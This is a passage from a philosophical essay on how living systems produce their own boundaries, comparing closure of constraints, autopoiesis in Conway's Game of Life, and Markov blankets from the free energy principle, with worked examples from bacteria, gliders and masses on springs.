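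The last step works only if exactly one possible repair system would turn *b* into *f*, because then *b* and *f* together determine Φ. Letelier and colleagues acknowledge that this condition seldom holds. Even when it does, it determines Φ only mathematically and doesn't identify the molecules that build the repair system.

Letelier and colleagues argue that autopoietic systems are a strict subset of (M,R) systems. This seems plausible, because nothing in Rosen's diagram has a location, whereas an autopoietic system must make itself a unit in space. Rosen claimed that no Turing machine could simulate an (M,R) system, but others dispute this.

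### Adding energy

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, follow Rosen in looking for closure among efficient causes, but find his account too abstract to identify those causes in a real cell. They also object that the theory of autopoiesis never explains how closure relates to the flow of energy and matter, and so does not clearly distinguish a cell from other circular chains. In the water cycle, for example, seawater becomes cloud, then rain, and runs back to the sea. None of these stages directs the making of another, and the ground and the sun shape the cycle from outside.

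For the link with energy they turn to the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who built on the idea that work is a constrained release of energy. Petrol burning in the open only heats the air, but in a cylinder it pushes a piston. People make the engine's cylinder, whereas a cell uses some of its work to build the structures that make that work possible. Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno proposed a similar idea in 2004, which they called *basic autonomy*. A system with basic autonomy manages the flow of matter and energy through it so as to build itself and control its exchanges with its surroundings. This requirement addresses a weakness of the 1974 model, whose catalyst could go on making links without any source of energy.

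### The definitions

In Montévil and Mossio's account, nothing is a constraint in itself, only in relation to a process and a timescale. Suppose that *A* becomes *B* over a time τ. Then *C* is a *constraint* on that process at τ if:

1. *A* becomes *B* differently under the influence of *C* than it would without it.
2. The features of *C* that make the difference stay the same over τ.

Blood vessels, for instance, carry oxygen close to every cell, which diffusion alone would not do. Their layout changes over months, but not in the time blood takes to circulate once through the body.

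One constraint *depends* on another if the second channels a process that produces the features the first needs for its job. The dependence is *direct* if no later process contributes to producing those features. A set of constraints is *closed* if it meets three conditions:

1. Each member depends directly on at least one other member.
2. Each member helps to produce at least one other member, directly or indirectly.
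3. The set can't be split into two closed sets.

Three parts of an *E. coli* cell living on lactose can illustrate this: the membrane, the enzyme that carries out the last step in making the membrane's most common lipid, and lactose permease, a transport protein that lets the sugar in.

All three are constraints. The enzyme speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged. The membrane keeps ATP and amino acids from drifting away, and changes little in the about 20 seconds a ribosome takes to build a protein. The permease changes shape as a lactose molecule passes through, then changes back. Lactose is not a constraint on its own digestion, because the cell breaks it down.

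| Constraint | Depends directly on | Helps to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Lipid-making enzyme | The membrane, which holds the ingredients together while a ribosome builds the enzyme | The membrane |
| Membrane | The enzyme, which completes its lipids | The enzyme and the permease |
| Permease | The membrane, in which it folds | The enzyme and the membrane, through many later steps |

The permease depends quite specifically on the membrane. In mutants that lack the membrane's most common lipid, part of the permease ends up upside down. The three constraints form a closed set because each has an entry in both columns and they can't be divided into two closed sets. The full set for a bacterium would also include ribosomes and many other constraints.

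Suppose the enzyme acts in 0.1 seconds and the membrane, which channels the enzyme's production, acts over 20 seconds. Subtracting the producer's timescale from each constraint's own gives 0.1 − 20 = −19.9 for the enzyme and 20 − 0.1 = +19.9 for the membrane. In any simple ring of constraints these differences add up to zero, so unless they are all zero, some must be positive and others negative. They can't all be zero if a constraint can't stay unchanged and be under construction on the same timescale. Montévil and Mossio therefore hold that closure always combines slow parts that make fast ones with fast parts that make slow ones.

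### What the test includes

The test improves on Di Paolo and Thompson's in one respect. Incoming glucose and outgoing acetate are materials in the flow, not constraints on it, so a scientist can't bring the glucose into the closed set by grouping it with the acetate. By this test, lactose inside the membrane isn't part of the bacterium either. The amylase that *B. subtilis* releases does count as part of it when the bacterium lives on starch, because the cell makes the enzyme, cutting starch doesn't use it up, and the sugar it frees supports the rest of the bacterium.

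The same conditions also define a part's function. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) contrast their account with two older views. Under most etiological theories, hearts have the function of pumping because natural selection favoured earlier hearts that pumped. Dispositional theories define a heart's function only by what it now contributes to some capacity of the body, which explains what the heart does but not why it is there. Some versions also have trouble denying functions to the parts of a hurricane. On the organizational account, pumping helps to maintain a body that in turn maintains the heart, so the heart's present activity helps to explain its continued existence. The account also provides a standard that a heart can fail to meet.

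Montévil and Mossio identify the constraint as the heart's architecture, which survives each beat and directs the transfer of energy to the blood. The energy itself comes from chemical stores in the heart's muscle cells. They separate the two because a constraint shouldn't give energy to what it acts on, as the heart seems to do with the blood.

A candle flame is harder to classify than a heart. Its wax and wick came from a candle maker, and the flame uses them up without replacing them. The rising hot gas that draws in fresh air might count as one constraint, but closure needs at least two that maintain each other. Mossio and colleagues also require the parts to contribute to the whole in different ways, and a flame has little division of labour.

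Convection cells, which form in a pan of oil heated from below, are a closer case. Oil rises in the middle of each cell and sinks at the edge. One could call the rising column and the sinking edge two constraints, each of which supplies the other with oil. The best reason not to is that the flow directs the oil and is renewed by it over the same period, the time the oil takes to go round once. However, Montévil and Mossio allow a constraint to stay steady through constant rapid renewal, and one could argue that the cell's pattern does this. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2017) think that closure outside biology is highly unlikely, but concede that it is controversial whether self-organizing systems driven by a flow of energy have simpler forms of self-determination.

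A nest raises the opposite problem, since the test seems to include it in the organism. Imagine a mouse that shreds straw and sleeps in it through a cold winter. The nest slows heat loss and barely changes overnight, so it is a constraint. It falls apart over several weeks, and the mouse's teeth and paws directly channel its repair. If the mouse would freeze without it, the nest also helps to maintain everything in the mouse, though only through many later processes. The definition allows indirect help, so by this test the nest is part of the mouse.

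Montévil and Mossio would probably resist this. They imagine a group of people in which some hunt and others cook, and deny that the group is one strictly closed system, because its members depend on the hunting only indirectly. They also say that an outside constraint belongs to a closed system only if the dependence between them is direct. This requirement could exclude the nest, but the permease and the enzymes in the mouse's gut also help only through many later steps. I can't see how directness alone could exclude the nest and keep the gut enzymes.

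Their better answer is a measure called the *tendency to closure*, meant for organisms that depend on one another, like the bacteria that share a patch of starch. One starts with a small volume inside a cell, enlarges it steadily, and counts the new dependencies it takes in. The count rises, peaks when the volume includes the whole cell with its membrane, then drops sharply and stays low until the volume reaches the next cell. For the mouse, the count would presumably drop sharply at the skin and rise only slightly at the nest.

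This gives sensible results, but it makes the boundary depend on how densely the dependencies are packed in space, which is a matter of degree. The investigator also needs some idea of where the organism is before choosing the first volume. Montévil and Mossio illustrate the measure with two highly simplified cells, so how well it works on a real organism is an open question.

### Is closure too liberal?

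Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, argues that theories of this kind attribute functions where there are none. He begins with a case from Christopher Boorse (1976). A hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the gas knocks out any scientist who tries to seal it. The leak persists because it knocks out scientists, but knocking them out isn't its function. Closure of constraints can handle this case, because a hole needs no upkeep and nothing in the laboratory is rebuilding it.

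Garson accepts that the requirement for different contributions probably excludes candle flames too. His own counterexample is panic disorder. Someone who has had a panic attack watches for odd bodily sensations, and this vigilance makes another attack more likely. The person also comes to believe, for example, that a certain yoga posture can cause a heart attack, and never learns that the posture is harmless because they avoid it. The attacks, vigilance and beliefs contribute in different ways to keeping the disorder going, yet clinicians describe them as dysfunctions.

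One reply is that functions belong only to parts that help to maintain the whole organism. Garson objects that this makes the theory less general, because its defenders also attribute functions to parts of ecosystems. Moreno and Mossio's book *Biological Autonomy* (2015) suggests another reply by distinguishing the parts that maintain an organism from those that regulate them. On this view, a regulator that signals danger when there is none is malfunctioning, no matter how well it perpetuates itself.

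Garson mainly criticized the 2009 version of the theory, and the 2015 definitions allow a more exact reply. Vigilance and false belief keep each other going, but neither directly rebuilds the other. The brain's machinery for changing connections between neurons rebuilds them, and vigilance affects only that machinery's input. The panic loop is therefore not closed by itself.

However, the panic loop is included again once the rest of the body is added to the set. Vigilance and belief now each depend directly on the neural machinery, and each indirectly helps to produce the other, which satisfies the first two conditions. The third condition is meant to keep separate systems apart, but it can't divide the set into a closed body and a closed panic loop, because the loop isn't closed on its own. Taken literally, the definition seems to make the false belief part of the organism and give it a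 function.

Strong connectedness would solve this by requiring a chain of dependence from every member of the set to every other. The body sustains the belief, but the belief sustains nothing in the body outside the loop, so this requirement excludes it. It also excludes the DNA of a virus that has infected a bacterium. Montévil and Mossio probably intend something like this, since they describe closure as mutual dependence.

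Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, thinks that trading counterexamples is a mistake because the theory is an effort to build models, not a definition. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that a model can't maximize generality, realism and precision at once, and Rider suggests that closure of constraints favours generality. On this view, fitting some odd cases damages the theory no more than the lack of frictionless slopes damages the idea of a frictionless plane. The test of the theory is whether it leads to good experiments. Montévil and the cancer researcher Ana Soto, for example, have used it to model how breast cells grown in a gel organize themselves.

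Garson had anticipated part of this defence. He points out that supporters of the theory also appeal to intuitions about flames and hurricanes when they set its limits, and that panic disorder is a real condition, not an invented example. Rider's reading protects the theory as a research tool but weakens it as an account of what belongs to an organism, because a useful model can leave out parts that an organism really has. Montévil and Mossio say they are describing general features of closure from which others might build models.

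### Does the timescale change the answer?

Once someone has chosen a process and a timescale, whether a structure stays unchanged is a physical question. An enzyme is altered while it holds the molecule it acts on, intact again when the reaction ends, and decayed some days later. But the choice of process can affect whether something counts as a constraint. A reaction that draws energy from ATP uses it up, so ATP is not a constraint on that reaction. If the process is instead the whole transfer of energy from the breakdown of sugar to that reaction, ATP begins and ends in the same state, and Montévil and Mossio count it as a constraint.

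The period over which one looks for closure matters more. For an adult mammal, Montévil and Mossio recommend considering processes that take anything from a fraction of a second to a substantial part of the lifespan, so that the slow maintenance of bone is included. But the proteins at the centre of the human eye's lens form before birth, and the body never replaces them. They bend light, and a person may use sight to find food, so they are constraints that help to maintain the body, even though nothing in an adult produces them. The lens core therefore belongs to the organism if the period studied runs from conception to old age, but not if it covers only the adult years, unless slowing the core's decay counts as producing it.

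This is a minor problem for *E. coli*, since a growing cell doubles nearly everything it has within one division. It is a bigger problem for animals that develop over years. In *Autonomy and Development*, Rama argues that being alive involves more than maintaining an organization, and that theories of organisms should recognize other goals. A tadpole, for instance, dismantles the tail that helped keep it alive. Montévil and Mossio can say that closure persists while the constraints in it change, but closure at one stage doesn't explain why the animal has legs at the next.

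López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, put time at the centre of the theory. They argue that closure in a physical system has to unfold over time, because constraints act, decay and are regenerated at different rates. Their starting point is a descendant of Rosen's diagram that separates the *fabrication* of components from their *assembly*. By deleting relations from it, they obtain weaker organizations and distinguish four conditions:

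- **Autonomy:** the system regenerates its own constraints while remaining open to material.
- **Goal-directedness:** it maintains itself in ways that favour its viability.
- **Agency:** it uses its own anticipation of what may happen to change how it interacts with its surroundings.
- **Open-endedness:** it can rebuild the variables and norms that define its future viability.

These are not evolutionary stages, and a system can have one without having the next. Agency begins with closure, but a closed system may still lack agency. This account is stricter than *Defining Agency*, which required an agent to regulate its interactions by a norm but not to anticipate anything. López-Díaz and Gershenson think that a tendency to return to a preferred state is too weak a criterion, since flames, hurricanes and thermostats can also show stable or recurrent behaviour.

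Whether *E. coli* meets the stricter standard depends on what counts as anticipation. A rising concentration of sugar usually means more sugar ahead, so one could call the bacterium's response a very short forecast or just a delayed reaction. López-Díaz and Gershenson propose experimental signatures for telling such cases apart, but describe them as provisional. They also accept that a closure diagram alone can't show that a particular organism is organized that way. Finding out requires interfering with the parts and seeing which ones the organism stops rebuilding.

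## Does a self-produced boundary exist without an observer?

Every test for closure requires the person applying it to choose the processes, the timescale or the place to start looking, and a different choice can move the system's boundary. Yet Maturana and Varela held that a living system draws its own boundary, regardless of who is studying it. They also wrote a good deal about observers, and some of it does not fit easily with that claim.

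### Two passages in one essay

On pages 80 and 81 of the 1980 book, Maturana and Varela write that autopoietic machines maintain an identity "independent of their interactions with an observer" and specify their own boundaries. On page 109 they write that to recognize such a machine, an observer must perform an *operation of distinction*, singling out a unit from its background, and must draw the unit's limits "in the same domain in which it specifies them".

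The two passages agree if the later one is only about how an observer recognizes a boundary that the bacterium has made. Maturana and Varela describe two ways the observer can fail to recognize it. An observer who has not understood the relations of production may draw the boundary somewhere else and so deal with a different unit. For instance, someone who looks at a laboratory dish with the naked eye sees a white dot and counts one thing where there are millions of bacteria. An observer may also be unable to interact with the unit at all, and so make no distinction, as was the case with bacteria before microscopes.

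Maturana and Varela also discuss observers who identify a group of living systems as an autopoietic unit merely because the group depends on its members' autopoiesis. If other relations define the group, they write, "the observer is mistaken". Nobody could be mistaken about a unit created by distinguishing it, so this passage is strong evidence that Maturana and Varela thought the unit existed before anyone distinguished it.

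The evidence that a self-produced boundary depends on an observer comes mostly from Maturana. His best-known principle, from a 1970 essay, is that everything said is said by an observer. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the principle applies to the statement that a bacterium has a membrane, and it doesn't follow that the statement creates the membrane.

Maturana's work on colour vision raises a more serious difficulty. In his introduction to the 1980 book, he recalls that he and his colleagues could not explain colour experience by mapping the coloured world onto the nervous system, because many different mixtures of light look the same. They had more success when they compared activity in the retina with the colours a subject reported. Maturana concluded that perception specifies an external reality rather than grasping one, because nothing in the operation of a closed nervous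 system separates perception from hallucination. If he is right, an observer can never check the boundary they draw around the bacterium against the one it produces, because every check is another perception.

Robert Cohen and Marx Wartofsky, who edited the series in which the book appeared, remark in their preface that describing these systems from outside already seems to violate the requirement that the systems refer only to themselves.

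Maturana and Varela's own example of the cell suggests a reply. They say people can recognize a cell without serious difficulty because they can interact with its membrane visually, mechanically and chemically. An intact membrane keeps certain dyes out of a bacterium, and a punctured one lets them in, whatever the observer expects. If Maturana answered that seeing the dye is also a perception, his doubt would extend to all of science, including the experiments on colour that led him to it, and would give no special reason to distrust boundaries.

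Varela's position was somewhat different. Maturana takes sole responsibility for the introduction and refers readers to *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979) for Varela's views. Gaul (2025) notes in *Biological Organisation and Viability* that the describer in Varela's book is properly an "observer-community". People in such a community share distinctions and can presumably correct one another's. Drawing a distinction still involves choice, because a community can adopt one criterion where another would have served.

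### What "independent of an observer" could mean

The phrase covers at least three claims, and someone can accept one of them without the others:

- *Existence:* the unit is there, and keeps itself going, whether or not anyone looks.
- *Location:* the unit's limit has one correct position, so two people who draw it differently can't both be right.
- *No choice:* nature dictates which processes, and which scale, the theory has to describe.

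A realist about self-produced boundaries holds that such a boundary exists, and lies where it does, whether or not anyone observes it. Di Paolo and Thompson are realists because they think the pattern of dependence among processes is there to be discovered. They don't claim that the observer has no choice, since they grant that the selection of processes is more or less arbitrary. Beer and colleagues also lean towards realism when they argue that an organism's limits of viability arise from within it, whereas most modellers impose such limits from outside.

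Constructivists hold that observers create units and their boundaries by describing them. Whitaker wrote in The Observer (1993), a newsletter he edited, that "systems are ascribed by observers". In the same issue, Hans-Erik Nissen was surprised that people who regard concepts as human constructs would ask what a system's organization *is*. He preferred to ask what organization he should assign to it.

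Gaul takes a position between the two. A physicist can describe a flask by its particles and a chemist can describe it by its concentrations, but no single particle has a concentration, so an observer has to connect the descriptions. Gaul therefore calls emergence "necessarily relative to an observer". But he also holds that an organization, once specified, determines which changes the system can survive, so an observer can still be wrong about many things.

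### A block in the Game of Life

McMullin began the exchange in the newsletter by asking about simple patterns in Conway's Game of Life. He wanted to know the structure, organization and boundary of each pattern, whether it was organizationally closed, whether it was autopoietic, and whether these questions had definitive answers. The Game of Life is a good place to ask because anyone can know the state of every square and all of the rules. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) sets out these rules. Each square has eight neighbours. At the next step, a live square with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead square with exactly three comes alive, and every other square is dead.

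Four live squares arranged in a two-by-two square form a *block*. Each has the other three as live neighbours, so all four survive. Twelve dead squares surround them. The four at the corners touch one live square each, and the eight along the sides touch two. None touches three, so they all stay dead and the block never changes. Does the dead ring belong to the block?

Beer, who began this line of work with *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* in 2004, counts the dead squares next to the live ones as part of the block. Gaul explains that an autopoietic individual needs a boundary, and Beer interprets these dead squares as the boundary. He treats the rules as a kind of chemistry in which a square and its eight neighbours are the reactants and the square's next state is the product. Dead squares are components just as live ones are, and staying dead is a process. One process enables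 another if its product is a reactant in the other. Neighbouring squares are always reactants for each other, so the block's sixteen processes form a closed network.

According to *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020), Beer found that the block meets both of Maturana and Varela's conditions, self-production and a self-made boundary. The glider and the blinker, a row of three live squares that flips between horizontal and vertical, also meet them.

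There is a good reason to include the ring. Suppose two more squares come alive along the top of the block, making a rectangle two squares wide and three high. If a block were only four live squares, the rectangle would contain two overlapping blocks. But its two middle squares have five live neighbours each, so they die at the next step and both supposed blocks disappear. Requiring a dead ring fits this outcome much better, because the rectangle then contains no blocks.

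A single stray live square can produce this rectangle if it sits above the block, in line with one of its columns, with one dead square between them. Two squares of the ring then have a third live neighbour and come alive, while the stray square dies. At the next step, the middle row of the rectangle dies and a square comes alive on either side of it. The result is a ring of six live squares, known as a beehive, that never changes again. The block ended at the first step if the dead ring is part of it, and at the second if not, so two people could agree about every square on the grid and still disagree about when the block ended.

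The ring in this example also gives the form little protection. *Simulated Autopoiesis in Liquid Automata* (2024) describes the boundary of such a form as its "contingent neighbourhood", the surrounding squares that must be on or off for it to survive. The paper points out that this boundary can't contain the form or shield it from disruption.

### Does the block maintain its ring?

Beer's boundary condition requires the network to generate and maintain the boundary. On an otherwise empty grid, however, the twelve squares around the block would stay dead even if the block were not there.

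When other live squares are nearby, the block can even make its ring less likely to stay dead. A square on the side of the ring touches two live squares in the block and three squares beyond the ring. If the rest of the ring is dead, the side square comes alive when exactly one of those three outer squares is live, which happens in 3 of their 8 possible arrangements. Without the block, all three would have to be live, which happens in 1 of the 8. A corner square touches five outer squares and comes alive in 10 of their 32 possible arrangements, with or without the block.

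Di Paolo and Thompson's test is to interfere with a process and see what stops. Switching on a square in the ring gives at least one live square in the block four live neighbours, which kills it, so the block depends on the ring. Switching off a live square doesn't bring any square in the ring to life, so the ring doesn't depend on that square. By this test, the ring is necessary to the block but outside it, as sunlight is to a plant.

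The test also finds no dependence among the four live squares, again because of redundancy. When one dies, the other three survive because each still has two live neighbours, and the missing square comes back because it has three. It seems wrong to conclude that the squares do not support one another, since a lone live square dies at once.

Beer's method therefore includes the ring in a closed network of sixteen processes, while the interference test excludes the ring and finds no closed network. Both results follow correctly from the rules of the game, so the rules can't determine which is right. Beer counts any influence on a square's next state as dependence, while Di Paolo and Thompson count only what a process can't continue without.

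Beer's broader sense of dependence also gives him no natural place to stop. The squares beyond the ring are reactants for the ring, the squares beyond those are reactants for them, and so on across the grid. Three different questions about the block lead to three different limits:

| Question | Squares needed to answer it |
|---|---|
| Which squares are alive now? | 4 |
| Will the live squares survive the next step? | 16 |
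| Will the ring still be dead after the next step as well? | 36 |

Each question has one correct answer. Fifteen squares, for example, are too few to guarantee that the live ones survive, because a live square in the sixteenth position would kill at least one of them. The location claim therefore holds once someone has said what the limit is a limit of. The no-choice claim fails, because nothing on the grid makes the question with the answer sixteen the right one to ask.

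The replies to McMullin support the same conclusion, because they differ about the block but not about what any square would do next. Conor Doherty, in The Observer, took the neighbouring squares as the boundary and thought the block organizationally closed, as Beer later did. But he said it was not really autopoietic, because it has no equivalent of metabolism, and called it "more like a rock". Whitaker doubted that the pattern was closed when considered apart from the computer that keeps it going, and thought its boundary somewhat arbitrary. He added that on another day he would probably have given marginally different answers.

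Whitaker also imagined disconnecting the monitor and every other device through which anyone could follow the game. He granted that something regular would still be happening in the circuits, but he no longer knew whether to describe it as data structures or as electrical states. This is a problem for the no-choice claim, but it doesn't affect whether the boundary exists. Suppose a fault switches off one square of the block while nobody can see it. The other three bring it back at the next step, whereas a dead square on an empty part of the grid stays dead, and this difference doesn't depend on anyone observing it.

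### The glider

A *glider* has five live squares, and every four steps it reappears one square further along a diagonal. It eventually leaves all its old squares behind, so nobody can identify it by its place or its material. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer adds 17 dead squares as its boundary, for a total of 22. The live squares can form two shapes, each with a mirror image, in four orientations, which gives 16 forms.

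The choice of boundary affects how many gliders there are. If every square on a grid is live with probability *p*, the expected number of gliders per position is

16*p*⁵(1 − *p*)¹⁷.

If a glider is defined to include all 17 dead squares around its live ones, the expected number on a random, half-full grid is 16/2²² per position, or about 4 per million positions. If an observer checks only the three-by-three frame around the live squares, which contains 4 of those dead squares, the expected number is 16/2⁹ per position, or 1 in 32. The second definition gives 8,192 times as many expected gliders on the same grid.

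Beer's stricter count seems better because it excludes patterns with live squares touching them, but he reports that interactions with the surroundings immediately destroy almost all the gliders that occur by chance on a random grid, even with a dead boundary. The boundary separates the five live squares from everything outside it, so nothing outside affects whether they survive the next step. But a glider also needs two dead squares to come alive at each step, and live squares beyond the boundary can interfere with those.

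Because the glider moves, Beer also needs a rule for deciding whether gliders at successive steps are the same individual. He uses what physicists call a *light cone*, the region that an influence from the glider could have reached. In the Game of Life, nothing travels faster than one square per step. The later glider counts as the same one if it lies entirely within the earlier one's light cone. The rules of the game fix the top speed, but Beer chose to use it to decide identity.

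The network that Beer and colleagues later worked out gives the realist a better argument. They showed that an algorithm can reconstruct all 16 forms of the glider from the links between its processes, without any information about where those processes are. The glider's shape therefore follows from how its processes depend on one another, which is close to what Maturana and Varela meant by a system that specifies its own boundary.

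However, the closed network is slightly smaller than the glider as Beer draws it. The 32 processes outside the network involve "waste" that the glider sheds as it moves. If someone removes these processes, the algorithm must restore them in an extra step before it can recover the complete form. Beer could draw the line around what the closed network contains or around the full pattern of 22 squares, and he has reasons for each.

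Beer claims only that the networks satisfy "an interpretation" of the conditions for autopoiesis, which leaves room for others. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* adopts "an autopoietic perspective" and divides everything that can happen to a glider into disturbances that destroy it and disturbances that don't. Beer chose that perspective, but once he has defined the glider, the rules of the game determine which disturbances destroy it, regardless of interpretation.

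### From squares to bacteria

One could object that the Game of Life is a poor test of self-produced boundaries. The ring around a block consists of dead squares, exactly like the empty grid beyond it, so the disagreement about whether the ring is part of the block is unsurprising. The membrane of *E. coli* is made of different material from the surrounding broth, and the membrane and the metabolism sustain each other. The interference test counts the membrane as part of the bacterium, although it excluded the ring from the block.

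The objection is a good one, and it shows that a claim about a boundary's location is useful when different methods agree on it. Looking for a change of material, measuring where a dye stops and tracing which processes depend on which all place the edge of *E. coli* somewhere in its two membranes and the wall between them. That layer is only a few hundredths of a micrometre thick, on a bacterium about two micrometres long. Nobody designed these methods to agree, so the simplest explanation is that the bacterium has an edge there. Placing the edge a micrometre further out would be wrong by any of these methods.

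The two sides disagree, however, about which processes belong to the system. The amylase of *B. subtilis* belongs if the criterion is dependence, but not if it is attachment. A better microscope would not decide between these criteria, because both sides already agree about where the enzyme is and what it does. Maturana and Varela may have partly noticed this. On page 109, where they explain how an observer recognizes a cell, they call the membrane "one of the boundaries" that the cell's autopoiesis generates.

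## How does a self-produced boundary differ from a Markov blanket?

Dependence and attachment are physical criteria for what belongs to a bacterium. A third criterion is statistical and comes from the *free energy principle*, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things and many other systems behave as if they were drawing inferences about their surroundings. In this theory, a system's boundary is a *Markov blanket*. Several supporters think the blanket captures or improves on Maturana and Varela's idea of a boundary that a living system makes for itself.

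### What a Markov blanket is

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988 to simplify calculations with probabilities. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, explain it with a burglar alarm. John, a neighbour, phones the owner when he hears the alarm, but he has tinnitus and sometimes phones when nothing is ringing. Anyone who knows whether the alarm is ringing and how bad his tinnitus is can work out how likely John is to phone. Learning whether a burglar, a cat or a power surge set off the alarm would not change the estimate, so the alarm and the tinnitus are the Markov blanket of John's call.

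More generally, suppose someone sorts a system's variables into an inside *I*, an outside *E* and a remainder *B*. Then *B* is a Markov blanket if

p(*I*, *E* | *B*) = p(*I* | *B*) p(*E* | *B*).

Once we know *B*, learning about the outside adds nothing to what we know about the inside. The two may be closely related before we know *B*, as long as *B* accounts for the whole relation.

### Three masses on springs

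Imagine three equal masses in a row between two walls. Identical springs join each mass to its neighbours and the outer masses to the walls, and heat keeps all three jiggling. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ be their distances from their resting places. If each spring has a stiffness of 1, the energy stored in the springs is

*U* = ½[*x*₁² + (*x*₂ − *x*₁)² + (*x*₃ − *x*₂)² + *x*₃²].

At a temperature of 1, in suitable units, the probability of an arrangement is proportional to e^(−*U*). This is a normal distribution, and multiplying out *U* gives its *precision matrix*, the inverse of the table of covariances:

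| Precision | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Middle | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Right | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Each mass has a 2 because it touches two springs, and each −1 marks a spring between two masses. The zeros are there because no spring joins the outer masses. Inverting the matrix gives the covariances, which measure how far the positions vary together:

| Covariance | Left | Middle | Right |
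|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The outer masses have a covariance of 0.25, so when one has moved to the right, the other probably has too. Once we know where the middle mass is, the covariance that remains is

0.25 − (0.5 × 0.5)/1 = 0.

The position of the middle mass is therefore a Markov blanket between the outer two. But nothing in the row produces its parts. Somebody made the masses and springs, and if the middle mass were removed, the others would not replace it. Blankets like this are also very common. In a row of 100 masses, each of the 98 inner masses is a blanket between the masses on its left and those on its right.

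### From blankets to living things

In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) divides the blanket into *sensory states* and *active states*. Sensory states respond to the outside and influence the inside, while active states respond to the inside and influence the outside. Friston suggests that in a cell, the membrane could supply the sensory states and the protein filaments beneath it could supply the active states. The AI researcher Andrew Critch later adapted this division to define the boundaries of agents.

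He then argues that a system with a blanket will appear to maintain itself, provided that the share of time it spends in each state settles down in the long run. The argument uses a quantity called *variational free energy*:

free energy = surprise + mismatch.

Surprise is high when the system is in a state it rarely occupies. Friston treats the internal states as if they encoded a guess about the external states, and the mismatch measures how far this guess is from their actual probabilities, given the blanket. The mismatch can't be negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. If a system's states tend to lower its free energy, it will look as though it is improving its guess and keeping itself in its usual condition.

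A "guess" in this sense can be just a statistical relationship, as in the row of masses. If the middle mass is at *x*₂, the left and right masses are each at *x*₂/2 on average, so the average position of the left mass can be read as a good estimate of where the right mass is. Nobody thinks the left mass is estimating anything, and Friston is careful to write that such systems "appear" to infer.

Friston illustrates the argument with a simulated "primordial soup" of 128 particles. Each has a position and a chemical state, and they influence one another only at short range. A force draws them towards the centre, and he prevents a random third of them from chemically influencing the rest. After about 2,000 simulated seconds, he records which particles have influenced which and labels the eight most densely connected ones as internal. The blanket consists of the particles that influence those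 eight, the particles those eight influence, and any other particles that influence this second group. On a plot of positions, the blanket surrounds the eight much as a membrane would.

Friston also stopped the internal, sensory or active particles from chemically influencing their neighbours. In each case the cluster fell apart, which he takes as evidence of autopoiesis. The test shows that the arrangement depends on the particles' activity, which can't be said of the row of masses. But the soup maintains only the arrangement of its parts. The same 128 particles are there from start to finish, and none of them makes another in the way that the catalyst makes links in the 1974 model.

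Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) propose in *The Markov blankets of life* that the presence of a blanket gives operational closure a statistical formulation. They also think it resolves what Varela called an "intriguing paradox", that an organism has to separate itself from its surroundings and still draw energy from them. A blanket separates inside from outside statistically, while its sensory and active states connect the two. Blankets can also nest, from organelles to cells to whole animals, and can extend beyond the skin. Kirchhoff and colleagues count the air bubbles of a diving water boatman as part of its blanket because the insect could not survive under water without them.

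Kirchhoff and colleagues recognize that the idea could cover too much. When two pendulum clocks hang from the same beam, its tiny movements can synchronize them, and the beam is a Markov blanket between them. They call this "mere active inference" and do not regard the clocks as autonomous. An autonomous system needs "adaptive active inference", which means it must choose among possible actions using a model of what each would lead to. For example, an animal that can't swim keeps away from the riverbank without first falling in.

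This requirement serves much the same purpose as Di Paolo's adaptivity, but a system could meet it without producing its own parts. Yet Kirchhoff and colleagues write that any system with a blanket "will embody recurrent processes of autopoietic self-generation". The clocks in their own example are a counterexample, since the clocks generate neither themselves nor the beam.

### Blankets in a model and blankets in the world

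Bruineberg and colleagues think this literature treats two different ideas as one. A *Pearl blanket* is a feature of a model, useful for calculating. A *Friston blanket* is supposed to be a real boundary between a system and its surroundings. The undisputed mathematics of Pearl blankets does not establish that Friston blankets exist. Bruineberg and colleagues quote Maxwell Ramstead and others, who claimed in 2019 that "we are letting the biological systems carve out their own boundaries" by applying the formalism.

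One of their examples is the knee-jerk reflex. When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's knee with a hammer, neurons in the spinal cord fire and the leg kicks. A command from the patient's brain can make the same neurons fire. If the command is the internal state, its Markov blanket includes the spinal neurons, which it affects, and the hammer, which also affects them. The hammer has to be included because, if we know that the neurons fired, learning that the hammer struck makes a command from the brain less likely. By this method the doctor's hammer is part of the patient's boundary. Self-production more sensibly excludes the hammer, since the patient's body neither makes nor maintains it.

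The second problem is that a blanket depends on which variables the model includes. Someone who records only the outer two masses in the row will find a covariance of 0.25 but no variable that explains it. The blanket appears only when they add the middle mass. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that a different threshold for counting two of Friston's particles as connected would have changed the connections from which he derived the blanket. This objection doesn't favour self-production, though, because tests for closure also start from a list of processes that somebody chose.

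Adding the free energy principle does little to narrow the range of systems that qualify. Bruineberg and colleagues cite work that applies the principle to the Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates the speed of a steam engine, and work that assigns a Markov blanket to the Earth's climate. They conclude that supporters of the principle can use blankets as a modelling tool, but need a separate argument to claim that blankets are real boundaries.

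In one of the 35 commentaries the journal printed on the article, Thomas Parr, who co-wrote *The Markov blankets of life*, accepts that a blanket is always relative to a model but denies that there are two kinds. He argues that some models have features that let us interpret the blanket as a boundary in space. His example is three beads joined by springs. The springs push the beads apart when they get too close, so an outer bead is very unlikely to cross to the other side of the middle one. This is a good account of when a statistical boundary is also a spatial one, but it doesn't address what made the middle bead.

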